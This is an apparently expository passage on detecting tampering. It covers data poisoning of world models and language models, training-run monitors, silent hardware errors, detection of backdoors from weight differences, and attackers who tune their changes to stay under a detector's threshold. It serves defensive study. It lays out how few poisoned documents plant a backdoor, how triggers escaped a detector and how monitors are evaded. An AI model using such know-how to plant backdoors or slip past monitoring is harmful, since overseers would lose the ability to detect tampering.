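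Neither score measures whether an example is harmful. The reference model may assign a lower probability to a question about a product launched last week than to a fluent poisoned answer.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, tested this kind of screen on world models, networks that predict how a robot's situation will change after each action. The robot plans by trying out actions in the world model. In their setup, a developer fine-tunes a world model on 5,000 logged transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and someone has altered the next state in up to a tenth of them. The screen compares every transition with the prediction of a clean reference model P:

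x_t = ‖z_{t+1} − P(z_t, a_t)‖

Here z is the state as the network encodes it, a is the action, and the bars give the length of the difference. A CUSUM test then runs along each trajectory, which is one recorded attempt at the task:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − κ)

Here m is the median residual on clean trajectories, and κ is a multiple of the typical distance from that median. Subtracting κ keeps the total near zero on clean data, as subtracting 0.5 did in the earlier CUSUM example. A trajectory's score is its highest total. Hu and colleagues chose the threshold to give false alarms on 5 per cent of clean trajectories.

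The screen was tested on crude poisoning and on a restrained version that kept the altered states about as far from the reference model's predictions as real states are.

| Task | Poisoning | AUROC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | Crude | 0.864 | 40% (20 of 50) | 6% (3 of 50) |
| Pushing an object | Restrained | 0.509 | 8% (4 of 50) | 6% (3 of 50) |
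| Walking | Crude | 0.665 | 20% (2 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Walking | Restrained | 0.520 | 10% (1 of 10) | 10% (1 of 10) |

At the 40 per cent detection rate in the first row, 50 poisoned trajectories would produce about 20 alarms. Fifty clean ones would produce about three, and 20 would be almost impossible by chance. A test that misses most poisoned trajectories can therefore still show a developer whether a batch of data is suspect. Against restrained poisoning, the screen is useless even for a whole batch, because four alarms in 50 look the same as three. That poisoning still lowered the robot's average return by 8 per cent on the pushing task and 11 per cent on the walking task.

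The evidence on false alarms is weak. With ten clean walking trajectories, the measured rate can only be a multiple of 10 per cent, so it can't confirm a 5 per cent target. One alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Hu and colleagues may also have used the same clean trajectories to set the threshold and to measure the false-alarm rate. If the threshold is the 95th percentile, calculated by the usual formula, one of ten scores or three of 50 will fall above it. These proportions, 10 and 6 per cent, match the rates in the table.

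Discarding the most surprising data can worsen the damage from poisoning. Hu and colleagues also tried a filter that removes the transitions with the largest residuals during training. In one test on the walking task, the average return was 866 for a clean model, 521 after poisoning without the filter, and 183 after poisoning with it. Returns varied by more than 300 between episodes, so the size of the filter's effect is uncertain. Hu and colleagues suspect that the filter mostly removed clean transitions, which is plausible because rare but genuine movements are hard to predict, while the restrained poison had ordinary residuals.

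### A few poisoned documents in a very large dataset

Screening gets harder still when the poisoned part is a tiny share of the data. Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pre-training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant across these dataset sizes. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

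This matters for any test that looks for a large poisoned share. Suppose a developer gives every document a suspicion score and checks whether the average has risen. There are N documents, clean scores have a standard deviation σ, and k poisoned documents each score δ higher. The poison raises the average by kδ/N, while chance moves it by about σ/√N. The ratio of the two is

k·δ / (σ·√N)

If k grows in proportion to N, the ratio grows with the dataset and the test gets better, but if k stays fixed, the ratio shrinks. The table assumes 1,000 tokens per document and poisoned documents that score three standard deviations above normal.

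| Poisoned documents | Rise in the average, 6 billion tokens | Rise in the average, 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of all documents | 7.3 standard deviations | 48 standard deviations |
| 250 documents | 0.31 standard deviations | 0.05 standard deviations |

Testing each document separately produces too many false alarms. A test that flags 1 per cent of clean documents would flag 60,000 of them in the smaller dataset and 2.6 million in the larger one, while finding at most 250 poisoned documents. A team that reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has only a 34 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document in the smaller dataset and a 1 per cent chance in the larger.

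A test might do better by looking for a few hundred documents that share something unusual, such as a rare phrase or a web domain that recently changed owners. Ordinary text also contains many phrases that appear in only a few hundred documents, so the search can only give the developer candidates to examine.

The company with the support model has the same problem on a smaller scale. Forty planted examples make up 0.2 per cent of its 20,000, too few to trigger an alarm that goes off when more than 1 per cent of examples look suspicious. The threshold should depend on how many poisoned examples it takes to do harm, and the company would have to measure that by planting some in a test run.

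### Signals to monitor during training

Monitoring a training run relies on numbers that the run itself produces. Three are cheap to record:

- Probe loss is the loss on a probe set, a fixed set of inputs that the model never trains on. The inputs are the same every time, so any change in the loss comes from the model.
- The gradient norm measures how strongly the current batch of data pushes on the weights. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes.
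- Update size is the distance the weights move in one step.

A fault can change the gradient norm and the update size by very different amounts. A learning rate set fifteen times too high makes the next update fifteen times larger but leaves the gradient unchanged at first. A corrupted gradient can change the norm far more than the update if the optimiser is Adam, which is widely used and divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its past gradients. If the gradients have been steady and one is suddenly 300 times too large, the gradient norm rises 300-fold, but with Adam's usual settings the update grows only about threefold. The corrupted gradient also keeps the divisor high for many steps, so fifty steps later the updates are still only about an eighth of their normal size.

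Poisoned examples that resemble ordinary ones produce ordinary gradients and updates. The probe loss won't reveal a backdoor either, unless the probe set contains the trigger. These signals are better suited to detecting changes in the training procedure and data that damages the model generally. In most of Wang's forked runs, held-out loss changed before the internal statistics did.

Or (2026), in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*, built a controller that checks the probe loss before accepting each update. The optimiser proposes new weights θ, and the controller computes

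v_t = y(θ) − ŷ_t

where y is the loss on 16 fixed examples and ŷ is a moving average of earlier accepted values. If v is at most a tolerance ε, the controller accepts the update. Otherwise it restores the last accepted weights along with the optimiser's memory. Restoring only the weights would leave the bad gradient in Adam's averages.

Or's tests of the controller used an image classifier and a small text model, with 20 random seeds and 250 training steps per run. Starting at step 120, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. The probe loss crossed the limit immediately, at step 120, so the controller could reject the update before it became part of the model. In runs without the controller, the probe loss jumped and recovered slowly. According to Or, a simpler rule based on training loss reacted later and often raised false alarms, because that loss also varies with the examples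 in each batch.

The result is weak evidence about tampering. The disturbance was deliberately severe, there was no attacker, and the manuscript has not been peer reviewed. It gives no numerical false-alarm rate, and it claims no false positives in one place but states in another that rollbacks "rarely" happen outside the disturbance. The probe set of sixteen examples also gives poor coverage. The image dataset has ten classes, so the set has one or two pictures per class, and damage to a single class might barely move the average.

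Slow damage can get past the controller because its reference is a moving average of the probe loss, which rises with the damage. If the probe loss rises by c at every step, v settles at c/α, where α is the weight of the newest value in the average. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the controller accepts a rise of up to 0.01 per step, or 1.0 over 100 steps, which is ten times ε. Or's proof limits the rise only to ε per step, so the permitted total grows with the length of the run. A second limit, fixed in advance from healthy runs, would cover this case.

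### Hardware errors that give no warning

Sometimes a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It resembles tampering with a training run, except that no one intends it, so it can be used to test these signals without an adversary.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) trained language models on computers known to be faulty. It found that the resulting errors can go unnoticed if developers watch only the training loss, though in extreme cases they cause a spike in the loss and ruin the model. The researchers had only a few such machines, because manufacturers and data centres remove most of them. They also trained each model entirely on a faulty machine, which makes the effects more visible than they would be in a large run with one bad machine among thousands.

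Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that a fault in one place can cause brief spikes in the loss and gradient norm, as well as lasting changes in the weights. Their detector identifies potentially harmful updates, and the training program then recomputes the last step. This effectively limited the damage in language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

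Recomputing a step would also help an operator find the cause of an alarm. If the same data and code give a different result the second time, the likely cause is a temporary hardware error. Poisoned data or an altered training script would give the same bad result again. A chip with a permanent fault might too, so the second computation should run on a different machine.

That comparison can also flag harmless differences. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research report on training with new types of chip, describes a test in which the team ran each component of the model on the new chips and on established ones before training. They marked any pair of results with a cosine similarity below 0.99 as abnormal. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Some components failed because of numerical errors, but others failed only because the two platforms generate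 random numbers differently. An operator who replays a training step therefore has to use the same random numbers as well as the same data.

A big spike in the loss doesn't necessarily mean big damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) injected errors into the training of language models and measured both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. Some errors faded as training continued, while others biased later updates and left lasting damage. The Adam example shows one way an error can last, since a single bad gradient distorts many later updates. An operator shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because the loss has returned to normal.

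Damage can also build up for a long time before it shows in the loss. In an early version of the model described in *SIGMA*, the team detected the instability only after 25,000 steps, when the loss suddenly diverged. The team then found that the average size of the weights in each layer dipped in the middle layers of the collapsed model, whereas in finished open models it generally increased with depth. An operator could check this at every checkpoint without running the model. The collapse was caused by a flaw in the design and training recipe, not an attack. The team found the pattern after the collapse by comparing one failed model with a few finished ones, and it reports neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate.

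### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

After fine-tuning, a developer can test the new model on fresh, trusted data. Hu and colleagues measured each world model's prediction error relative to the size of the state. On the pushing task, this error rose from 0.080 before fine-tuning to 0.171 after fine-tuning on restrained poison, so a check after training would have caught the poison that the screen before training missed. On the walking task, it rose only from 0.092 to 0.110. Random corruption of the pushing data raised the error to 0.176, so a high error is a sign of bad data but doesn't show whether the corruption was deliberate.

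A backdoor needs a different comparison, because the model behaves normally on data without the trigger. Hashes are no help, since fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look at the direction of the change instead. For a weight matrix W, they compute

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σ σ_i·u_i·v_iᵀ

This is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into parts ranked by strength. σ_i is the strength of a part, and u_i is the direction in which it pushes the layer's output. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. While the model runs, they measure the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They record the highest and lowest values in normal use and flag any prompt that produces a value outside that range. The method needs no fine-tuning data or examples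 of the trigger.

The false-alarm rate follows from the same ranking argument as the threshold for healthy runs. After n − 1 normal prompts, the next one has a probability of about 1/n of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same probability of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1 per cent takes about 256,000 prompts. The true rate may be much lower, because one odd prompt can set new extremes in several directions at once.

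The tests used language models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Full fine-tuning, unlike LoRA, changes all the weights. The tests also included models with poisoned reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| How the backdoor got in | Flagged before the answer starts | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats | False alarms on exam questions |
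|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger types | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| LoRA, a fifth type (mtba) | 27% | 67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Full fine-tuning, three types | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

In most cases the alarm came before the model generated any of its answer, early enough to block it. A residual on a controller's commands can't give a warning that early. But the method can't find the backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

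The paper's introduction gives a detection rate of 93 to 100 per cent, which leaves out the result in the second row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the chats they used to set the normal range, so the detector learned to treat them as normal. Detection was much better with different trigger words.

The range also keeps adjusting during use. A prompt that sets off the alarm widens the range, so the same trigger may go undetected the next time. An operator can avoid this by freezing the range after calibration, or by excluding flagged prompts from it until someone has reviewed them.

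The direction of the change was a more reliable signal than its size. On five models with poisoned human feedback, the method flagged 98.7 to 100 per cent of triggered prompts, with a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent. A test of how far the activations moved overall caught 11.5 to 97.4 per cent, depending on the model, at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. Broader changes were harder to detect. On three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of certain topics, the method flagged 36 to 95 per cent of questions on those topics.

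The comparison also depends less than a screen does on the share of unusual data. In the fine-tuning data of OLMo, an open model, about 0.1 per cent of the sampled examples involved prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and three directions reflected them. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the examples, but no direction matched it. The method responds to what the model learned from the data, so forty planted examples could show up if they change the model strongly enough.

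Subtracting the base model from the fine-tuned model can only reveal what fine-tuning added. If the publisher of the support company's base model planted a backdoor before release, both models contain it and it won't appear in the difference. The company could compare the base model with an earlier model it was built from, if one exists. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried the method on the weights alone, without a base model, and detection ranged from perfect to near chance.

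### Detectors trained on contaminated data

The trigger words in ordinary chats had contaminated the data that defined normal behaviour. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect of such contamination using recordings from a water treatment testbed. They trained eleven detectors on data that was supposed to contain only normal operation. They then contaminated the training data by 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of its clean size, either by adding random attack readings, by adding the attack readings closest to the normal average, or by adding noise to normal readings. With three random seeds, this gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

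For each trained detector, they chose a threshold on clean, labelled data and kept it fixed during the test. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of attacks found. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows seven of the eleven detectors.

| Detector | What it measures | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
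| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with the nearest training points | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Distance from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
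| Histograms | How rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate the reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Most of the detectors that performed best on clean data were among the most fragile. Adding random attack readings equal to 1 per cent of the clean data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 score from 0.848 to 0.335. About 12 per cent of the readings in the benchmark are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.22.

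How each detector works suggests why. The nearest-neighbour detector keeps 50,000 training readings, and at the 1 per cent level about 500 of them are attacks. A later attack probably resembles at least five of these, so the detector gives it a low anomaly score. PCA summarises all the readings in a few broad patterns, which 1 per cent of the data hardly changes. Such stability can come with weaker detection. The isolation forest's F1 never fell, but it missed 42 per cent of attacks even with clean training data.

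Choosing a threshold on clean data couldn't fix the fragile detectors because, once contaminated, they no longer ranked the cases correctly. The robot-arm monitor had the same problem on a new task. The experiment also made detection easier by giving the defender labelled examples of attacks for choosing the threshold, which an operator looking for a new kind of tampering wouldn't have.

In another respect it may overstate the damage. Ozbek and colleagues split the readings at random for every model except the LSTM autoencoder, so the training data could contain attack readings taken a few seconds before those in the test data. Contamination from a different attack than the one being tested might do less harm. They used data from only one plant, and their finding that added noise had a small effect applies only to the one noise level they tried.

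Thresholds set from healthy runs have the same weakness. Suppose one of the 19 drives used to set the car's threshold was tampered with, and its residual peaked at 3 km/h while the others stayed below 1 km/h. If the threshold is the highest score, it will be 3 km/h, and the same tampering will never set off an alarm. Using 99 drives and setting the threshold at the fifth-largest score protects against this, because up to four tampered drives can't push the threshold above the highest healthy score.

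## What an attacker who knows the threshold can do, and the replies

Even a threshold set from clean runs gives limited protection against an attacker who knows it, because they can keep the tampering small enough to avoid or delay an alarm. The detector's value then depends on how much harm the attacker can do without triggering an alarm.

### Why a perfect detection rate can mislead

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), tested detectors on a room-sized water treatment plant. One of the plant's controllers doses the water with acid to keep its pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage the membranes and pipes. The researchers modelled how the acid pump changes the pH and computed the residual. They then applied a stateless test, which checks each residual separately like a Shewhart test, and a stateful test, which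 accumulates evidence like a CUSUM. Both had a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent.

Both tests detected false pH readings that made the controller add too much acid. When a compromised pump ignored commands to stop, only the stateful test raised an alarm. The stateful test also easily detected several random attacks, so its detection rate on those would be 100 per cent.

That rate depends on who chose the attacks. An attacker who knows the model and the threshold can keep the tampering close to the expected behaviour, and the detector may then catch none of it. The screen that Hu and colleagues tried on robot data became useless against poisoning restrained like this. Urbina and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker always evades the detector, and they measure the damage instead of the detection rate.

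### Harm without an alarm

One way to evaluate a detector is to plot the most harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm against the mean time to false alarm. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lets the attacker do more harm undetected. To compare two detectors fairly, an engineer sets both to the same mean time to false alarm and prefers the one that allows less harm. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, a 2016 poster by Urbina and colleagues, plots such curves for a stateless and a stateful test, with the maximum harm in metres and the time between false alarms in minutes.

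A simple bound explains why accumulating evidence helps. Suppose the attacker can set the residual to any value, measured in standard deviations of its healthy noise. A Shewhart test with a limit of 3.72 accepts every residual up to 3.72, so 100 readings can add up to 372 without an alarm. A CUSUM that subtracts 0.5 from each residual x and alarms at a total of h stays silent only if

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ < h + 0.5·n

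With h = 8.52, the sum over 100 readings has to stay below 58.5. Both detectors have a mean time to false alarm of about 10,000 readings, but the CUSUM allows less than a sixth of the sum that the other detector allows.

Urbina and colleagues compared detectors on their testbed, on data from a working control system with more than 100 controllers, and in simulation. At the same level of false alarms, stateful tests limited the harm better than the stateless tests used in the vast majority of earlier papers. An integral controller could also limit the harm from undetected attacks on actuators, probably because it corrects any lasting error that it can measure. Undetected attacks on sensors were easier to mount. A false reading misleads the controller, as with the pump whose flow meter read too high.

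Later work keeps the trade-off but defines harm differently. In a 2017 study of windowed chi-squared tests, Tunga and colleagues compared detectors by how far an attack could push the plant's state without raising an alarm. In research on covert adversaries, who tailor their tampering to the detector's false-alarm limit, harm is the size of the shift multiplied by the detection delay.

### The most harmful shift

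This second definition suits an attacker who adds a constant error to noisy readings. The noise eventually sets off an alarm, and the harm is the total error added before then. The CUSUM formulas given earlier give the delay before the alarm. The next table assumes a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 readings, a CUSUM tuned to the actual shift, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Shift | Threshold h | Average delay (readings) | Harm (shift × delay) |
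|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.52 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.01 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.03 | 2.02 | 2,560 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56 |

If the attacker cuts the shift from 1 to 0.1, detection takes 40 times as long, so the total harm before detection rises. Cutting the shift from 0.03 to 0.01 only about doubles the delay, because a detector with this threshold would raise a false alarm after 10,000 readings on average even without tampering, so the total harm falls. The harm is greatest at a shift of about 0.033.

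If the car's speed readings have noise of 1 km/h and arrive ten times a second, a harm of 77 is equivalent to a speed error of 7.7 km/h sustained for one second, or about 2.1 metres of distance. A speed error of 0.033 km/h doesn't matter to a driver, but it matters more to a program that calculates the car's position by adding up its speed readings, because the errors add up too.

A different definition of harm can change which shift is worst. If damage grows with the square of the shift, as it does for some kinds of wear, the damage in the four rows is 15, 6, 2.3 and 0.6, so a large, short-lived change works best for the attacker. If only a tracking error above 5 km/h counts as harm, none of these shifts does any by itself.

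The table also favours the defender because it applies to one who knows the size of the shift in advance, and defenders rarely do. The next table uses the same approximation to find the worst shift for three detectors, each with a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 readings.

| Detector | Worst shift | Average delay (readings) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to the actual shift | 0.033 | 2,300 | 77 |
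| CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 | 0.08 | 3,600 | 290 |
| Shewhart test with a limit of 3.72 | 0.27 | 3,600 | 960 |

By Moustakides' result, no test with the same mean time to false alarm can guarantee that harm stays below the 77 in the first row. To lower this limit, an engineer has to accept more false alarms, take more precise readings, or find a signal that the attacker's change affects more strongly.

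### Rarer false alarms give the attacker more room

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) works out how the worst shift depends on γ, the required mean time to false alarm. The attacker knows γ and chooses a constant shift μ to suit it. The paper calls the attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to γ, so the alarm comes about as late as a false alarm would.

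The attacker stays covert if μ·√γ stays bounded as γ grows. Each tampered reading adds μ²/2 of evidence on average, so γ readings add γμ²/2. If the attacker halves the shift μ each time the operator makes false alarms four times rarer, this total stays the same, and waiting longer doesn't help the detector. When μ = 1/√γ, the delay is 0.563·γ for large γ. For example, the table's shift of 0.01 at γ = 10,000 gives a delay of about 5,640 readings.

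According to the formulas, the most harmful shift is about 3.3/√γ and causes harm of about 0.77·√γ, so as γ grows, the shift shrinks and the harm increases.

| Mean time to false alarm (readings) | Worst shift | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 77 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033 | 770 |

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay in detecting a fixed shift, but making them 100 times rarer lets an attacker who adapts do ten times the harm. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of drives, the car's detector must average 700,000 readings between them. The greatest harm is then about 640, or 18 metres of position error instead of 2.

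Keeping γ secret helps very little. In the first table, shifts from 0.01 to 0.1 all do at least 56 units of harm of a possible 77, so an attacker whose guess at the best shift is off by a factor of three still does about three quarters of the possible harm.

The 2025 paper treats the signal as continuous, but real detectors take separate readings, so their totals overshoot the threshold. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, proved that this overshoot becomes negligible as the shift shrinks, if the readings meet certain conditions. They checked these conditions for normally and exponentially distributed readings, and in both cases the worst shift again shrinks as 1/√γ. The same scaling holds when an attacker increases the variance of normal readings instead of shifting their average.

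Both papers assume independent readings, a known healthy distribution and a constant shift. Correlated noise would change the numbers, and an attacker who can vary the shift over time might do more harm than the papers' figures show.

### A learned score and a physical limit under attack

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compares how well several defences work against a fixed attack and against an attacker who knows their thresholds, using simulated data from 100 jet engines. A neural network reads sensor data from 30 cycles and predicts how many cycles the engine has left, and a language model uses the prediction to decide whether to order maintenance. In the tests below, the attacker alters the sensor readings slightly to make a healthy engine look as if it is about to fail.

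One defence is a learned score, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a window of sensor readings is compared with healthy data and works much like the chi-squared statistic. Another relies on physical limits. An engine's remaining life can't rise without a repair, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle the engine runs, so the monitor compares each new prediction with the last 30 it accepted for that engine. The researchers also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs, and a rule that rejects predictions whose uncertainty is too high.

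| Defence | Healthy windows flagged | Healthy windows that lead to needless maintenance, fixed attack | The same, attacker who knows the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Uncertainty rule | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Learned score | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physical limit | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The learned score is the best defence against the fixed attack, but it fails on half the windows against an informed attacker. The researchers found a way past it on every window they tried, with a median change of 54 cycles in the predicted life. The score measures how unusual the readings are, so it doesn't limit how far the prediction can move. With the physical limit, the undetected change can't exceed the gap between the prediction and the limit plus the alarm threshold. An operator can calculate this maximum before any attack.

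Some of the physical check's advantage in this comparison may come from memory, as with stateful tests, and not from physics alone, because the check uses the engine's history while the learned score depends only on the current window. A learned score that also used past windows would have been a useful extra baseline.

The 4.6 per cent also applies to an attacker who gets one attempt against an untouched history. An attack that continued and adapted at every window caused needless maintenance on 63.8 per cent of healthy windows, and the monitor never raised an alarm before the first harmful decision. Each accepted prediction became part of the reference for the next, a problem shared by adaptive thresholds and memory banks that update on their own errors. The physical limit still slowed the attack, which needed at least four windows to reach a harmful decision. Arunkumar and colleagues describe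 this attacker as idealised, so 63.8 per cent is an upper bound on what a real one could achieve.

The persistent attacker still usually succeeded against a stricter threshold. For a version of the monitor with a shorter history, raising the permitted share of flagged healthy windows from 5 to 20 per cent reduced the attacker's success rate only from 86.8 to 77.5 per cent. It also raised the estimated cost of human review from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

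### When no detector can separate clean from poisoned readings

Some attacks leave no evidence in the readings. If one speed sensor reads 100 km/h and another reads 90, and an attacker may control either one, no calculation on the two numbers can show which is right. A third sensor can settle it if the attacker controls only one of the three. In general, the operator needs at least 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity to determine its true value when an attacker controls up to q of them.

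*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) extends this to learned controllers that balance the load between the cells of a mobile phone network. A monitor watches the network and switches to a simpler, verified controller when the network's state gets too close to a safety limit. Many of the monitor's readings come from phones, which an attacker can own, while others come from counters inside the base stations.

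Without measurement noise, a monitor that leaves the learned controller alone inside a normal operating zone can guarantee safety only if the readings still determine the state when any 2q channels are removed. If this condition fails, a safe history and an unsafe one can produce the same readings, so more training data, more computing power or less noise won't help a detector tell them apart. A slightly weaker condition is enough if the monitor needs only a safety-related quantity, such as the total load, instead of the whole state.

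Al-Eryani contrasts this with an earlier neural network detector for poisoned phone network data, which caught 62 to 99 per cent of attacks, depending on how strongly the attacker distorted the values. Those rates apply where detection is possible and don't show where it becomes impossible.

In a simulated network of six cells with six phone-based channels and two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel. With a third trusted counter, it could tolerate corruption of all six phone-based channels at once, as long as the operator knew which channels to trust. Surprisingly, two neighbouring counters did better than two placed far apart. An operator can check the condition for this tolerance before deployment, but the result depends on the network's layout.

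When the condition fails, the monitor has to give up either safety or availability. In one simulation with a safety limit of 1, a monitor that used a misleading estimate never intervened, and the true state reached 52.9. A monitor that checked every state consistent with the readings, and intervened if any of them was too close to the limit, kept the peak at 0.58, but the attacker could still force it to switch to the backup controller.

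The attack in the proof needs an exact model of the network. It left detectable traces in 92 per cent of random trials when the attacker's model was 1 per cent off, and in 76 per cent when it was 0.5 per cent off. An attacker's incomplete knowledge therefore gives an operator some protection, but the operator can't rely on it. The tests used a simplified linear model, not a working phone network.

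### Alarms caused on purpose

An attacker who can't evade a detector may set it off deliberately. When given sensor readings chosen to trigger it, the monitor built by Arunkumar and colleagues sent 96.1 per cent of decisions to a human. It made no wrong maintenance decisions as a result, but it stopped being useful, at an estimated cost of $43 per decision. Operators who face hundreds of unexplained alarms may also raise the threshold or ignore the detector, which would help a later attack.

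Comparing the share of decisions sent for review with the false-alarm rate of a healthy fleet is a partial defence. If a fleet normally sends at most 5 per cent of its decisions for review and the share suddenly rises to 50 per cent, the rise is evidence of tampering or a shared fault. The researchers suggest testing for such a rise and limiting the number of reviews per engine, but they tried neither.

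### Four replies and what they assume

Defenders can also hide something from the attacker or keep something the attacker can't change. Each of the following replies depends on a different assumption.

| Reply | The attacker must not see | The attacker must not change | Tampering that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signal added to the command | The signal | The equipment that adds it | A constant error added to genuine readings |
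| Secret probe set | The probe inputs | The program that scores them | A backdoor whose trigger is not among the probes |
| Redundant sensors | Nothing in particular | More sensors than the design allows for | An error common to all the sensors |
| Signed records | The signing key | The stored copies and the checking program | Data that was already wrong when someone signed it |

The random signal, usually called a watermark, helps when an attacker replaces the sensor readings with recorded or invented ones. The car's computer might add small random changes to the throttle, which cause small changes in speed that would be missing from a recording made last week. Al-Eryani traces this approach to Mo and Sinopoli and points out that the monitor has to control an actuator, so a monitor that only reads data can't use it.

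A larger watermark allows faster detection, but it makes the throttle move more, which increases wear and makes the ride rougher. Suppose the watermark changes the speed by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 km/h at each reading, and the sensor noise is 1 km/h. Readings that lack the watermark then provide 0.005 of evidence each, as much as a constant shift of 0.1. By the CUSUM approximation, detection takes about 600 readings, or one minute, at a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 readings. Doubling the watermark reduces this to about 220 readings.

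The attacker in Rani's proof controls the command channel, so they would see a watermark added before that point and, with an accurate model, could reproduce the right response. The watermark also does nothing against an attacker who adds 0.03 km/h to genuine readings, because those readings still respond to the throttle. The harm of 77 calculated above therefore remains possible.

A secret probe set protects a model in training or a finished controller. If tampering noticeably changes the output for 1 per cent of inputs, 299 probes chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. An attacker who knows the probes can leave those 299 outputs unchanged, which reduces the chance to zero. The company with the support model should therefore score its checkpoints on a separate machine, because anyone who can alter the training script can probably also read a probe file stored beside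 it.

Each use of the probes may expose them, so the company would need to replace them from time to time. But a new set has a different average loss. If the loss varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.8, the average losses of two sets of 256 sequences typically differ by about 0.07. In Wang's healthy runs, the standard deviation of the loss was only about 0.01, so changing the probes could set off an alarm by itself. Scoring the old and new sets on the same checkpoint removes the offset, but it takes extra computation and requires a checkpoint that the attacker hasn't touched. This arithmetic doesn't show how well secret probes would hold up against a determined attacker.

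A redundant sensor helps because a residual may contain only part of a sensor error, about one twenty-first in the earlier Kalman filter example. If the car relies on that residual, the worst harm rises from 77 to about 1,600, or 45 metres of position error. Directly comparing the sensor with a second, independent one of the same quality preserves the whole error but multiplies the noise by √2, so the worst harm is about 109, or 3 metres.

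As with the pump's second flow meter, this works only if the sensors share nothing the attacker can alter, so one trusted sensor on separate wiring may help more than several on the same network. The extra hardware also adds its own faults and false alarms, and the operator needs a rule for what the car should do when the sensors disagree.

Signed records of data, weights and thresholds prevent an attacker from quietly rewriting the reference that a detector uses, but a signature can't show that the contents were sound. An attacker also doesn't always need to forge anything. Al-Eryani notes that a phone can truthfully report a poor connection that its owner has caused, and every signature check will pass.

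A fixed reference has to be recent to be useful. Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating the engine's reference only at inspections. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the persistent attacker's success rate fell to 48.0 per cent, from 63.8 per cent with no fixed reference. With an inspection every 50 cycles, it rose slightly to 65.5 per cent, because the old reference no longer matched the engine. Frequent inspections cost money, and the method assumes that each one is reliable.

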